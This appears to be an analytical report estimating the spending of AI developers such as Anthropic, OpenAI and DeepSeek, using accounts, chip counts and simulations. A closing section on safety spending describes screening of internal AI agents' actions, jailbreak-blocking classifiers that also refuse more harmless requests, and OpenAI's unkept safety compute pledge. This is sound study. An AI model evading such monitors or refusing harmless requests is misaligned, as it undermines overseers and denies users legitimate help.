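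The gap is smaller in DeepSeek's 2025 figures. The company spent 1.2 billion yuan on infrastructure, more than its total booked costs of about 980 million yuan, which included salaries.

A loss can also be far larger than the money a company spent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes rise in value too, and under accounting rules the company must record the increase as a loss. Its operating loss, which excludes these changes, was $693 million. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts its cash flow for the same six months at plus $3.9 billion.

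### Money raised and money left

A company can only spend money that it has received, so outsiders can cap its past spending without seeing its costs:

total cash spent = money raised + cash from customers − cash left

Money raised includes loans. To use the formula for a shorter period, an analyst adds the cash that the company had at the start.

MiniMax's results for the first half of 2026 can be used to test the method. The company held $1,050 million at the start, raised HK$4.82 billion (about $614 million) in its listing, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*, and held $1,323 million at the end. It therefore used about $341 million of investors' money. Adding its revenue of $117 million gives spending of about $458 million. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*, by 卜, gives a cost of sales of $96 million. Together with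 MiniMax's reported expenses for research, sales and administration, this comes to $450 million. The close match is somewhat lucky, since the expenses include shares given to staff and the formula ignores unpaid bills. But the method should work well for a company that rents its computing and books most costs soon after paying them.

A cap on spending can be far too low if it leaves out customers' money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion, so SemiAnalysis, quoted by Zvi, concluded that the company had burned $9.4 billion since its founding. That is correct as a net figure, but Anthropic spent over $16 billion on computing alone in the last 18 months of that period, and customers paid for much of it. Revenue was about $0.5 billion in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Adding this revenue to the $9.4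 billion gives total spending of about $31 billion, which is enough to cover the computing and everything else.

The net figure is still useful for testing older press reports. If Anthropic's cash flow was positive $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, it had used up about $13.3 billion by the end of 2025. The Information reported that the company burned $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, and Epoch AI cites a projected 2025 loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. Subtracting both from the $13.3 billion leaves about $2.5 billion for 2021 to 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. The three figures are compatible, although a loss is not quite the same as a fall in cash.

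The cap is weaker when other companies borrow to supply a developer's chips. According to Hindustan Times, companies set up for the purpose have borrowed money to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteeing much of the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion on the day Anthropic's prospectus appeared. Anthropic raised none of this money itself, and only its rent payments will appear in its accounts. The formula can still cap what Anthropic has paid, but it is a poor guide to the value of the chips Anthropic can use. Anthropic's past costs also exclude $321 billion in leases that it had signed but that had not yet begun at the end of June.

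Supplier credit has a similar effect for a shorter time. A developer that pays its cloud bills 90 days late has used three months of computing that its cash balance does not yet reflect. ChinaTalk reports that Z.ai's suppliers gave it both long-term and short-term credit. An analyst can correct for this by adding unpaid bills to the total, but only if the developer publishes a balance sheet.

Moonshot has not published one. It had raised a total of more than $5.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. That total sets only a loose upper limit on the cost of Kimi K3, whose pre-training probably cost between $12 million and $116 million on the assumptions used earlier. The total may also be out of date. In *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August*, Leung relays reports of a $3.5 billion round in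 the summer, and it is unclear whether the $5.5 billion includes it.

Leung also mentions a reported agreement that gives Moonshot access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its investors. At $2 per chip per hour, a year's use would be worth about $350 million. The formula includes this cost if Moonshot pays in cash, but not if Alibaba supplies the chips on credit or in exchange for shares, because Moonshot can then use them without spending any of the money it has raised.

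The method could not be applied to DeepSeek before 2026 because Liang had financed the company privately, as The Information reported, so there was no fundraising total to subtract from. Its first outside round raised more than 50 billion yuan in June. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) puts Liang's own contribution at 20 billion and the state AI fund's at 1 billion, well below the maximum of 5 billion implied by the list of larger investors. DeepSeek's spending of 11 billion yuan is well within what it raised, but its cash balance is not public, and High-Flyer's chips could add computing that DeepSeek never paid for.

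### How well the earlier estimates did

Several estimates from earlier sections can be compared with company accounts or with reports about those accounts. The two later figures for OpenAI come from leaked accounts, and the DeepSeek figure comes from The Information.

| Quantity | Earlier figure | Later figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing, 2025 | $6.8 billion (Epoch AI) | $7.3 billion | 7% too low |
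| OpenAI's cloud spending, 2025 | $16.3 billion (press reports) | nearly $17 billion paid to Microsoft | Close, but the two cover different things |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2025 | about $9 billion (projection) | about $19 billion for all research and development | Possible, but perhaps too low |
| DeepSeek's servers | $1.6 billion by January 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | about $170 million spent on infrastructure during 2025 | Not directly comparable |

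Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic was public well before the prospectus; Wallstreetcn's *Is the Core of AI Competition Shifting* (2026) discussed it in April 2026. Epoch AI took $4.1 billion for training from The Information and added $2.7 billion for inference, calculated from a reported gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. The close result shows that The Information had good sources, but it is not evidence that an estimate from chip counts or megawatts would have come as close.

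The prospectus is less helpful for testing how Epoch AI divided the total. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", Tom's Hardware reports, and does not disclose how it splits the cost between research and service. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware estimated the split of the $8.95 billion computing bill as follows:

- $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, which is Anthropic's reported cost of revenue
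- up to $640 million for free access to Claude
- at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude

Even the last figure is more than 20 times what MiniMax or Z.ai probably spent on research compute in the same six months. However, it depends on Anthropic's unpublished rule for dividing computing costs between research and service. A company about to sell shares benefits from assigning more of those costs to research, because investors judge it partly by its gross margin. Moving a tenth of the computing bill from research to service would cut Anthropic's margin from 85% to 80% without changing what it spent. A company that keeps spare chips for busy hours and runs experiments on them at night could reasonably assign their cost to either use.

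OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 have the same limitation. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, summarise them as revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft. Those payments are near the $16.3 billion that the press had reported for OpenAI's cloud spending. But they can include a share of OpenAI's revenue, which would overstate cloud spending, and they leave out chips rented from other companies, which would understate it. The two errors may have cancelled out.

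The test of OpenAI's research compute is weaker still. *OpenAI spent $34B last year; DeepSeek valued over $50B*, an item from the news aggregator PulseAugur, puts 2025 research and development spending at about $19 billion. The earlier projection of $9 billion for research compute fits within that total. But in 2024 computing took about $5 billion of a $7.8 billion research budget, and the same share in 2025 would be about $12 billion, a third more than the projection.

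Suppliers' documents can fill some gaps in a developer's accounts, but they go out of date quickly. Where's Your Ed At obtained figures showing that Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud business $1.35 billion in 2024. This is a lower bound on its computing costs, because Anthropic also rented from Google. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years (quoted in Willison, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic's prospectus put its deals with SpaceX's AI business at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice after the first few months, so it may never spend most of that sum.

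The same passage complicates estimates of what xAI spends. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of two data centres where it also rents capacity to Anthropic. An analyst who attributes the cost of all the chips there to Grok will overstate the model's cost, and will count the rented chips twice if they then add Anthropic's rent to an industry total.

SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate for DeepSeek is the hardest of the estimates to check. It covers servers bought up to January 2025, while the reported $170 million covers purchases and rents during the rest of that year, so both could be right. DeepSeek's booked costs are a better test. If DeepSeek had owned $1.6 billion of servers and written them off over four years, it would have booked $400 million in hardware costs in 2025, but its total booked costs were about $140 million. Allowing $50 million for staff leaves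 at most $90 million for hardware, and at that rate it would take about 18 years to write off the servers.

DeepSeek therefore almost certainly did not carry the whole fleet in its own accounts. It may still have used one of that size, because SemiAnalysis counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer. DeepSeek's costs would look much as reported if High-Flyer owned most of the chips and charged little or nothing for them, or if SemiAnalysis counted too many. The 11 billion yuan that DeepSeek spent in 2026 also converts to about $1.6 billion, but the match with the estimate is a coincidence, because DeepSeek spent that money at least a year later. A proper test of the estimate would add up what DeepSeek and High-Flyer had paid for servers by January 2025 and remove any sales between them.

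## Combining the evidence into a range

Chip counts, technical papers and leaked accounts seldom give the same cost for an opaque developer, because each covers a different part of the spending. An analyst can combine them in five steps:

1. Fix the scope: which costs, in which months, at which company, and at what kind of price (market rent or what the developer paid).
2. List the evidence and trace each item to its origin.
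3. Convert each item into an upper or lower bound and write down the assumptions behind it.
4. Combine the bounds.
5. Change one assumption at a time to see which moves the result most.

Evidence without prices can still help with the third step. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, which it did not name. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, notes that Meituan described the chips as having less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and suggests the older 910B. From the 910B's speed and the model's roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Cunningham estimates that the final run took 33 days. The cost of running the cluster for a year is therefore an upper bound on the cost of the final run, but by that estimate it is about 11 times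 too high.

The simplest way to combine bounds is to take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. This works only if every bound holds. If five independent bounds each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. An analyst should therefore not let an unreliable bound narrow the range by itself.

### Copies of one source

In July 2026 a purported transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread on the Chinese internet. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, published it but warned that software had transcribed the audio without separating the speakers, that names and numbers could be wrong, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript. Huxiu's summary puts DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably Nvidia's Hoppers.

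Jiemian, The Low Down, Cunningham and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also drew on the leaked transcript, so all five publications count as only one piece of evidence. Suppose a report of some figure is three times as likely to appear if the figure is true as if it is false. Five independent reports would multiply the odds that the figure is true by 243 (3<sup>5</sup>), but one report and four copies would multiply them by only three.

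A later article can still add new evidence. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Liang had paused a new funding round, partly out of frustration at the online reports of his comments. That makes it more likely that the meeting took place, though Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and Liang's reaction doesn't confirm any number in it. Cunningham's own calculations test whether some of the hardware claims are technically possible, not whether Liang made them.

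### Monte Carlo simulation and shared errors

When several inputs are uncertain, multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives the lowest and highest results but doesn't show how likely they are. Monte Carlo simulation estimates the likelihood by repeating the calculation many times with random inputs, as Denain and Wu did for the share of research compute used for final runs. From 50,000 repetitions, they took the median and the range containing 90% of the results.

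Utilisation and price are drawn from log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Such a value is never negative and is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The ends of the ranges used earlier, 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for price, are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so one draw in five falls outside each range.

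With these distributions, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro has a median cost of $25 million on H800-class chips, and 80% of results fall between $15 million and $44 million. The earlier range of $12 million to $54 million, found by multiplying the extremes, contains about 93% of results. More draws would make these percentages more exact, but would not correct the estimate if the real utilisation was 50%.

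Denain and Wu used the same draw of utilisation and price for all models because they think both depend mainly on the market and the period. Suppose a developer trained four models, each of which cost $5 million if utilisation was high and $15 million if it was low, with equal chances. If utilisation varied independently across the four, there is a one-in-eight chance that the total is $20 million or $60 million, and otherwise it is between $30 million and $50 million. If utilisation was the same for all four, the total is always $20 million or $60 million. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will expect the errors to cancel and report a range that is too narrow.

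The problem grows with the number of models. Suppose ten models each have a median cost of $10 million and a 90% range of $5 million to $20 million. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is about $86 million to $136 million. If the errors are fully shared, the range is $50 million to $200 million. Real errors usually fall between these two cases, since one team may use the same chips better on one model than on another.

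A proportional error shared by two cost estimates cancels out in their ratio. If an analyst overstates the hourly price by half for two developers that pay the same rent, both costs are too high, but the ratio between them is unaffected. For example, Cottier and colleagues used two pricing methods whose costs differed about twofold, but the yearly growth in costs was almost the same, at 2.5-fold using cloud rents and 2.4-fold using owners' costs.

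### When two estimates disagree

A bottom-up estimate starts from the work done, such as the FLOP in a training run, and adds the other costs. A top-down estimate starts from a total, such as a fleet of chips or a sum of money, and subtracts what went to other uses. If the two are independent and their ranges overlap, an analyst can average their logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose a bottom-up estimate is $100 million, give or take a factor of two, and a top-down estimate is $300 million, give or take a factor of four. The second estimate's error is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the first gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is about $125 million.

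Averaging ranges that don't overlap makes no sense, because at least one of them must be wrong or measure something else. It is best to look for differences in scope first, then period, then ownership, and to consider dishonesty last. A lie could explain any gap, so an analyst who assumes one too early will stop looking for ordinary mistakes.

Estimates can also differ in scope because they use different units. SemiAnalysis counted about 50,000 Hopper chips at DeepSeek, while the leaked transcript gives the equivalent of 20,000. But if 30,000 of the chips SemiAnalysis counted were H20s, which are much slower in training, its total comes to only about 24,500 H100-equivalents. The two figures are then close, though they are 16 months apart and DeepSeek probably gained and retired chips in between.

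The right conversion also depends on whether the chips are used to train models or run them. According to Cunningham, the transcript treats DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips as equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models but puts it at eight or ten to one for large training runs, which would make the same allocation equal to only 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwell chips.

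Funding totals often cover a different period from the spending being estimated. DeepSeek raised about $7 billion in its first outside round and nearly $16 billion in a later one, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Neither sum can be used to estimate the cost of V4, because DeepSeek released it in April 2026, before either round had closed. DeepSeek planned to spend the later money on data centres and chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash just weeks after closing its first $7 billion*, and these will serve future models and customers.

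Ownership can explain a gap between two estimates when a parent or cloud company pays for the chips, as Google does for DeepMind. It is reasonable to suspect a false figure only after ruling out all such explanations. An impossible number, such as one that implies a training run used 92% of a chip's peak speed, is stronger evidence of a false figure than a large gap between estimates.

### DeepSeek's development cost for one year

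The example below estimates the cost of developing DeepSeek's models in the year to March 2026, with computing priced at market rent. It counts V4-Pro and V4-Flash, based on Denain and Wu's lag of one quarter between spending and release. The estimate is slightly low because it leaves out updates to V3 from the same period.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, both models | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Calculated from DeepSeek's report |
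| Utilisation | 35% | 23% | 15% | Assumption: Denain and Wu's range |
| Price per H800-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 | Assumption: Denain and Wu's range |
| Cost of pre-training | $15 million | $32 million | $69 million | Calculated |
| Post-training, compared with pre-training | 10% | 30% | 100% | Assumption: no direct evidence |
| Final training runs | $16 million | $41 million | $137 million | Calculated |
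| Multiplier for research compute | 4.4 | 8.1 | 10.4 | Assumption: same as MiniMax, Z.ai or OpenAI |
| Research compute | $71 million | $334 million | $1.4 billion | Calculated |
| Staff | $32 million | $66 million | $207 million | Assumption: 150, 200 or 300 people at $210,000, $330,000 or $690,000 |
| Bought data and other costs | $5 million | $15 million | $50 million | Assumption: little evidence |
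| Development cost | $108 million | $415 million | $1.7 billion | Calculated |

DeepSeek probably trained V4 at least partly on Blackwells, not H800s. This hardly affects the middle column, because under the earlier assumptions a rented or smuggled Blackwell costs $2.08 to $2.17 for the work that an H800 does in an hour. The figures for bought data are small because DeepSeek seems to do much of its data work itself. In The Low Down's translation, Liang says that half of the core researchers are labelling data and that DeepSeek can't afford as much high-quality annotation as American companies. The staff line already includes those researchers' time.

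The high column is 16 times the low one, which is much too wide a range. If each of the four assumptions behind the research compute has an independent one-in-ten chance of exceeding its high value, the chance that all four do is one in 10,000.

The low column is also inconsistent. Denain and Wu calculated the multipliers for MiniMax and Z.ai using the same ranges for utilisation and price. If chips in China generally ran at 35% utilisation instead of 23%, those two companies' final runs cost less than Denain and Wu estimated, and their multipliers should be higher. Higher multipliers would cancel out the lower cost of DeepSeek's final run, so utilisation and price matter only where DeepSeek differs from the other two companies. With both at their middle values, the low figure rises to about $153 million for research compute and $190 million for development cost.

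The chip count limits the high column. At $3 an hour, $1.4 billion would pay for about 54,000 H800s for a year, more than twice as many H100-equivalents as either count. A fleet of 25,000, slightly above the larger count, would cost $657 million a year at that price. Adding the high values for staff and data gives $914 million, even if none of the chips served customers. The chip count is weak evidence, because Liang was asking for money, which gave him a reason to make the fleet look small. ChinaTalk also reports that, in the transcript, DeepSeek is said to be able to get some "noncompliant chips", and it is unclear whether the 20,000 includes these.

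The combined range is therefore about $190 million to $910 million, with a middle value of $415 million. According to Huxiu's summary, Liang said that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover research and all other costs, which is consistent with a total somewhat below $1 billion. But the remark comes from the same document as the 20,000-chip figure, so it isn't independent support.

Of the remaining assumptions, the multiplier matters most. Changing it alone moves the middle estimate to between $260 million and $510 million. The range is $360 million to $600 million for the post-training assumption and $380 million to $560 million for the staff assumption. An analyst who knew DeepSeek's total GPU-hours for the year would need neither the multiplier nor the post-training assumption, so that number would be more useful than another estimate of V4's pre-training.

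DeepSeek's reported costs provide a top-down comparison, but before adjustment they don't overlap with this range. The Information's figures imply total booked costs of about $140 million for 2025. That total is broader in scope because it includes serving customers, but the prices also differ. Huxiu's transcript mentions writing servers off over three or five years. By the earlier calculation, that works out to $1.20 to $1.91 an hour for an H100 in use 80% of the time, less than the $2.12 assumed here.

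The two sets of figures also cover different periods. DeepSeek booked costs of about $12 million a month in 2025 and $25 million a month in the first seven months of 2026. If it spent evenly within each period, its costs for the year to March 2026 were about $183 million. Free use of chips owned by High-Flyer could explain most of the remaining gap. If High-Flyer supplied 10,000 H800s for free, adding their market rent of $186 million would bring the total to about $370 million, close to the middle estimate. The number of free chips is a guess, so this match shows only that the two sets of figures are compatible.

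### Do Chinese models cost a tenth as much to train?

Xiong Wei, an analyst at the investment bank UBS, said in July 2026 that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as their top foreign peers (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says*). She attributed part of the gap to smaller models, but more of it to better algorithms and engineering. *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) repeats the estimate without adding evidence.

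In December 2025, Xiong put the capital expenditure of leading Chinese internet companies at about a tenth of that of their American peers, according to Yicai's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. By September 2026, she was making a similar claim about research and development, saying that costs at some Chinese developers might be less than 10% of those at foreign ones, as reported in Zhang's *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for capital expenditure, research budgets and training runs. Even for capital expenditure, a UBS marketing document gives a smaller gap than Xiong did, with top American cloud companies spending six to eight times as much as Chinese ones.

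A tenth may be too high for research budgets. By the earlier estimates, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent 4% to 5% as much on research compute in the first half of 2026 as Anthropic spent on research and its own use of Claude. But that compares whole companies, and Anthropic may simply have run far more experiments and built more models.

Cost estimates for American training runs are mostly guesswork. Xiong acknowledges that leading American developers do not publish the technical details, so UBS estimates what share of its parameters an American model uses at a time. Epoch AI's assumptions for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 give a final run of $130 million to $1.2 billion. V4-Pro's share of the middle column above is about $33 million, or 3% to 25% of the GPT-4.5 figure. A tenth is well within this range, but so are ratios that would support very different conclusions about Chinese efficiency.

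The two costs being compared should also use the same kind of price. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 is based on a rental price, while Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million for GPT-4 is based on the cost to an owner. Using these figures, V3 cost 14% as much as GPT-4. Using an owner's cost for V3 as well, about $4.1 million, lowers that to 10%.

V3 also came out 21 months after GPT-4, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year. If it falls threefold a year (an assumption), any developer could have matched GPT-4 by then for about 15% of the original cost, so most of the tenfold gap would come from the date rather than the country. The adjustment is smaller for newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. At the same rate of decline, that delay alone should make a model 24% to 42% cheaper, so a measured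 cost ratio of 10% would correspond to 13% to 17% for models of equal ability on the same date.

Lombard Odier, a Swiss bank, objects that many claims about the cost advantages of Chinese models underestimate the effect of distillation. This is a good objection to Xiong, who credits engineering, but not to the ratio, because distillation lowers what a developer spends. UBS's estimate of one tenth is believable as a rough ratio of spending, but UBS has not shown that Chinese developers can build an equally capable model at the same time for a tenth of the money.

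### How cost errors affect forecasts

A large error in cost causes a smaller error in a forecast date when spending is growing fast:

shift in years = log(size of the error) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a developer's spending triples every year. If it spends $100 million now, its spending will reach $10 billion in 4.2 years. If it actually spends $1 billion now, that will take 2.1 years. The table shows how much other errors in the spending estimate shift the date, using the growth in training costs that Cottier and colleagues found and the growth in compute spending at OpenAI (threefold) and Anthropic (fourfold) from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

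| Size of the error | 2.4-fold growth a year | 3-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 4.8 times (the whole range for DeepSeek) | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 times | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |

At threefold to fourfold annual growth, a tenfold error in the cost estimate moves the forecast date by about two years. That would hardly matter for a forecast decades ahead, but it is long compared with the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Forecasters estimating when a Chinese developer will match today's best American model should therefore extrapolate from test results before relying on cost.

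The formula assumes the error stays the same size and the growth rate is right. Both assumptions fail if the scope changes between dates. Comparing V3's $5.6 million final run in December 2024 with the $334 million of research compute behind V4 in April 2026 would suggest that DeepSeek's costs grew about 22-fold a year, but pre-training FLOP for its largest model grew about 2.3-fold a year. At the 22-fold rate, DeepSeek would pass Anthropic's current spending of roughly $40 billion a year within about 19 months.

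## What safety spending consists of and where it sits in the accounts

Most safety spending is already included in the totals estimated so far. Researchers who study whether models deceive users are on the same payroll as those who make models faster, and both groups run experiments on the same chips. To separate safety spending from the rest, an analyst needs to know what each person worked on and what each chip was used for, and even developers with audited accounts seldom publish that.

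### The parts and their place in the accounts

| Part | What it includes | Where the cost would normally appear |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Pay of people who study how models go wrong and how to prevent it | Research and development |
| Computing for safety research | Experiments on models, and training runs that test safety methods | Research and development |
| Testing before release | Attempts to make a new model misbehave, and tests of dangerous skills | Research and development |
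| Outside evaluators and auditors | Their fees, and the staff time and computing they need | Research or administration, or nowhere if a government pays |
| Monitoring and filters in use | Software that checks what users ask and what models answer or do | Cost of revenue for paying customers, research for models at work inside the company |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the finished model against theft | Several lines, including capital expenditure |
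| Legal compliance | Lawyers, registrations and the reports that laws demand | Administration |

Spending on monitoring can appear in two places in a developer's accounts, depending on whose AI agents are monitored. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. If each check cost a tenth of a cent, the month's screening cost a little over $1 million. This would be a research expense because the agents were working for Anthropic, while the same check on a paying customer's agent would be part of the cost of revenue.

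Security spending is harder to find in the accounts. Anthropic has built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security practices and has studied how to run them cut off from outside networks, but gives no cost. The engineers' pay is probably counted under research and development. New servers or buildings would count as capital expenditure.

Anthropic's prospectus has no separate item for safety spending. In the September draft, Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, though it warned investors that this research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled people. Tom's Hardware lists the main costs in the public version as cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. The published cost breakdowns for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI don't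 have a safety line either.

Accounting rules are unlikely to require companies to report safety spending separately soon. A new American standard will make listed companies split their expenses further, but by type, such as pay and depreciation, and not by purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its stockholders on that public benefit at least every two years, but the report doesn't have to include a dollar figure.

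Developers also have reasons to understate or overstate what they disclose. Zvi thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, as one might expect from a company selling shares. Anthropic gains from a high figure when it talks to regulators or recruits safety researchers.

### Three definitions

A narrow definition of safety spending covers only research and testing meant to find out whether models are dangerous and to make them less so. A middle definition adds the everyday work of preventing misuse, and is closest to how the term has been used so far. A broad definition adds anything that makes a model's output less harmful or keeps it legal, even when the developer does it mainly for another reason.

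| Activity | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on whether models deceive their testers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filters that block help with making weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting model weights from theft | No | Only what goes beyond ordinary commercial security | Yes |
| Training a model to follow instructions | No | No | Yes |
| Political content control required by Chinese law | No | No | Yes |

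Estimates of safety spending probably depend most on how they treat instruction training. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. This took less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. Raters preferred a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion, and the retrained models invented fewer facts and wrote somewhat less toxic text. OpenAI called this alignment research, but it would have been worth doing for the product alone. Post-training now takes a much larger share of computing than it did in 2022, so an analyst who counts all of it as safety could make the total several times larger.

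Anthropic argues that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. If training powerful models therefore counted as safety spending, nearly the whole research budget would qualify, and the figure would no longer distinguish one developer from another. A better test is to count work as safety spending only if a developer that cared only about sales would not have done it. Nobody can directly observe what such a developer would have done, but the test at least rules out a pre-training run needed for a developer's next product.

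Spending on political content control can be hard to separate from other safety spending. Chinese law has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023, and a 2024 technical standard calls for providers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and exposure of personal information. A developer may use one team, one question bank and one filter for all of these risks, so the political part may not appear separately in its accounts. Even if it did, people who object to the censorship would not count it as safety spending, while a Chinese regulator would.

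An analyst who excludes the cost of complying with China's content rules from the middle definition should also exclude compliance costs elsewhere, such as the cost of blocking Holocaust denial to comply with German law or song lyrics to avoid a copyright suit.

### Disclosed shares of computing and staff

The best recent figure for safety's share of computing comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July.

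Press reports disagree about what another figure from the same release, 12%, measures. Soni and The Indian Express give it as the safety share of research carried out by AI, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports a range of 6% to 12% for safety, depending on the type of research, which supports Soni's reading.

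Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, it came to about $356 million, probably more than MiniMax or Z.ai spent on all research computing in the same six months. This calculation applies one week's share to half a year, and the share may change a lot from week to week. If safety research used 6 of 100 units of computing and a big training run then added another 50, the safety share would fall to 4% without any cut in safety work.

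The 6% also depends on how Anthropic classified computing that advanced safety and capability equally. Soni reports that Anthropic counted it as capability, which makes 6% a conservative figure. Anthropic has not said how much of this computing there was. If it was another 20% of research computing, counting half of it as safety would raise the share to 16%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 26%. A developer that counted such work as safety could therefore report a much higher share for the same activities.

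Figures for staff are older and come mostly from people who left. In August, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, that about 30 people had been working there on the safety of future, more general AI and that about 16 remained. At the annual pay range used earlier, $210,000 to $690,000, 30 people would cost $6 million to $21 million a year. That is less than 0.3% of OpenAI's $7.8 billion research and development budget for 2024. The estimate covers only one kind of safety work and leaves out the people who tested products and watched for misuse.

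### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this and disbanded it less than a year later. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never delivered the 20% and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the amount at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

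The pledge was also vague. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. Both readings refer to the computing OpenAI had in 2023. Because the company was growing so fast, it could have kept its promise while devoting only a tiny share of its computing to the problem. Suppose it had 100 units a year at the time of the pledge and tripled its computing every year, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. Setting aside 20 units a year would come to 2% of the total, and setting aside five would come to 0.5%.

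That doesn't mean OpenAI met its pledge, because the team lasted only ten months. A share of 1% to 2% is less than even the 5% reading requires, unless OpenAI's computing had grown at least two and a half times in that period. In 2024 the company told American senators that it had committed the computing to AI safety, not to one team. If safety is defined broadly, a developer could meet such a promise by counting work it already planned to do.

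### What filters cost to run

Monitoring is the best-measured part of safety spending, because a developer can compare its computing use with and without a filter. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate, smaller models that read a conversation and stop answers that would help someone make weapons. In tests of the first version, the share of attempts that got past Claude's defences fell from 86% to 4.4%. But the filters raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused more harmless requests.

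Anthropic's researchers have since greatly reduced the compute the filters need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that begins with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe checks everything and passes only the suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a separate filter model. For a typical open model, a probe needs about 377,000 FLOP per token, while even a small separate filter model needs about 8 billion.

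The table compares four versions. Cunningham and colleagues report how much computing each version uses relative to the older system. The third column converts this to a share of the cost of running Claude, assuming the older system added 23.7% to that cost.

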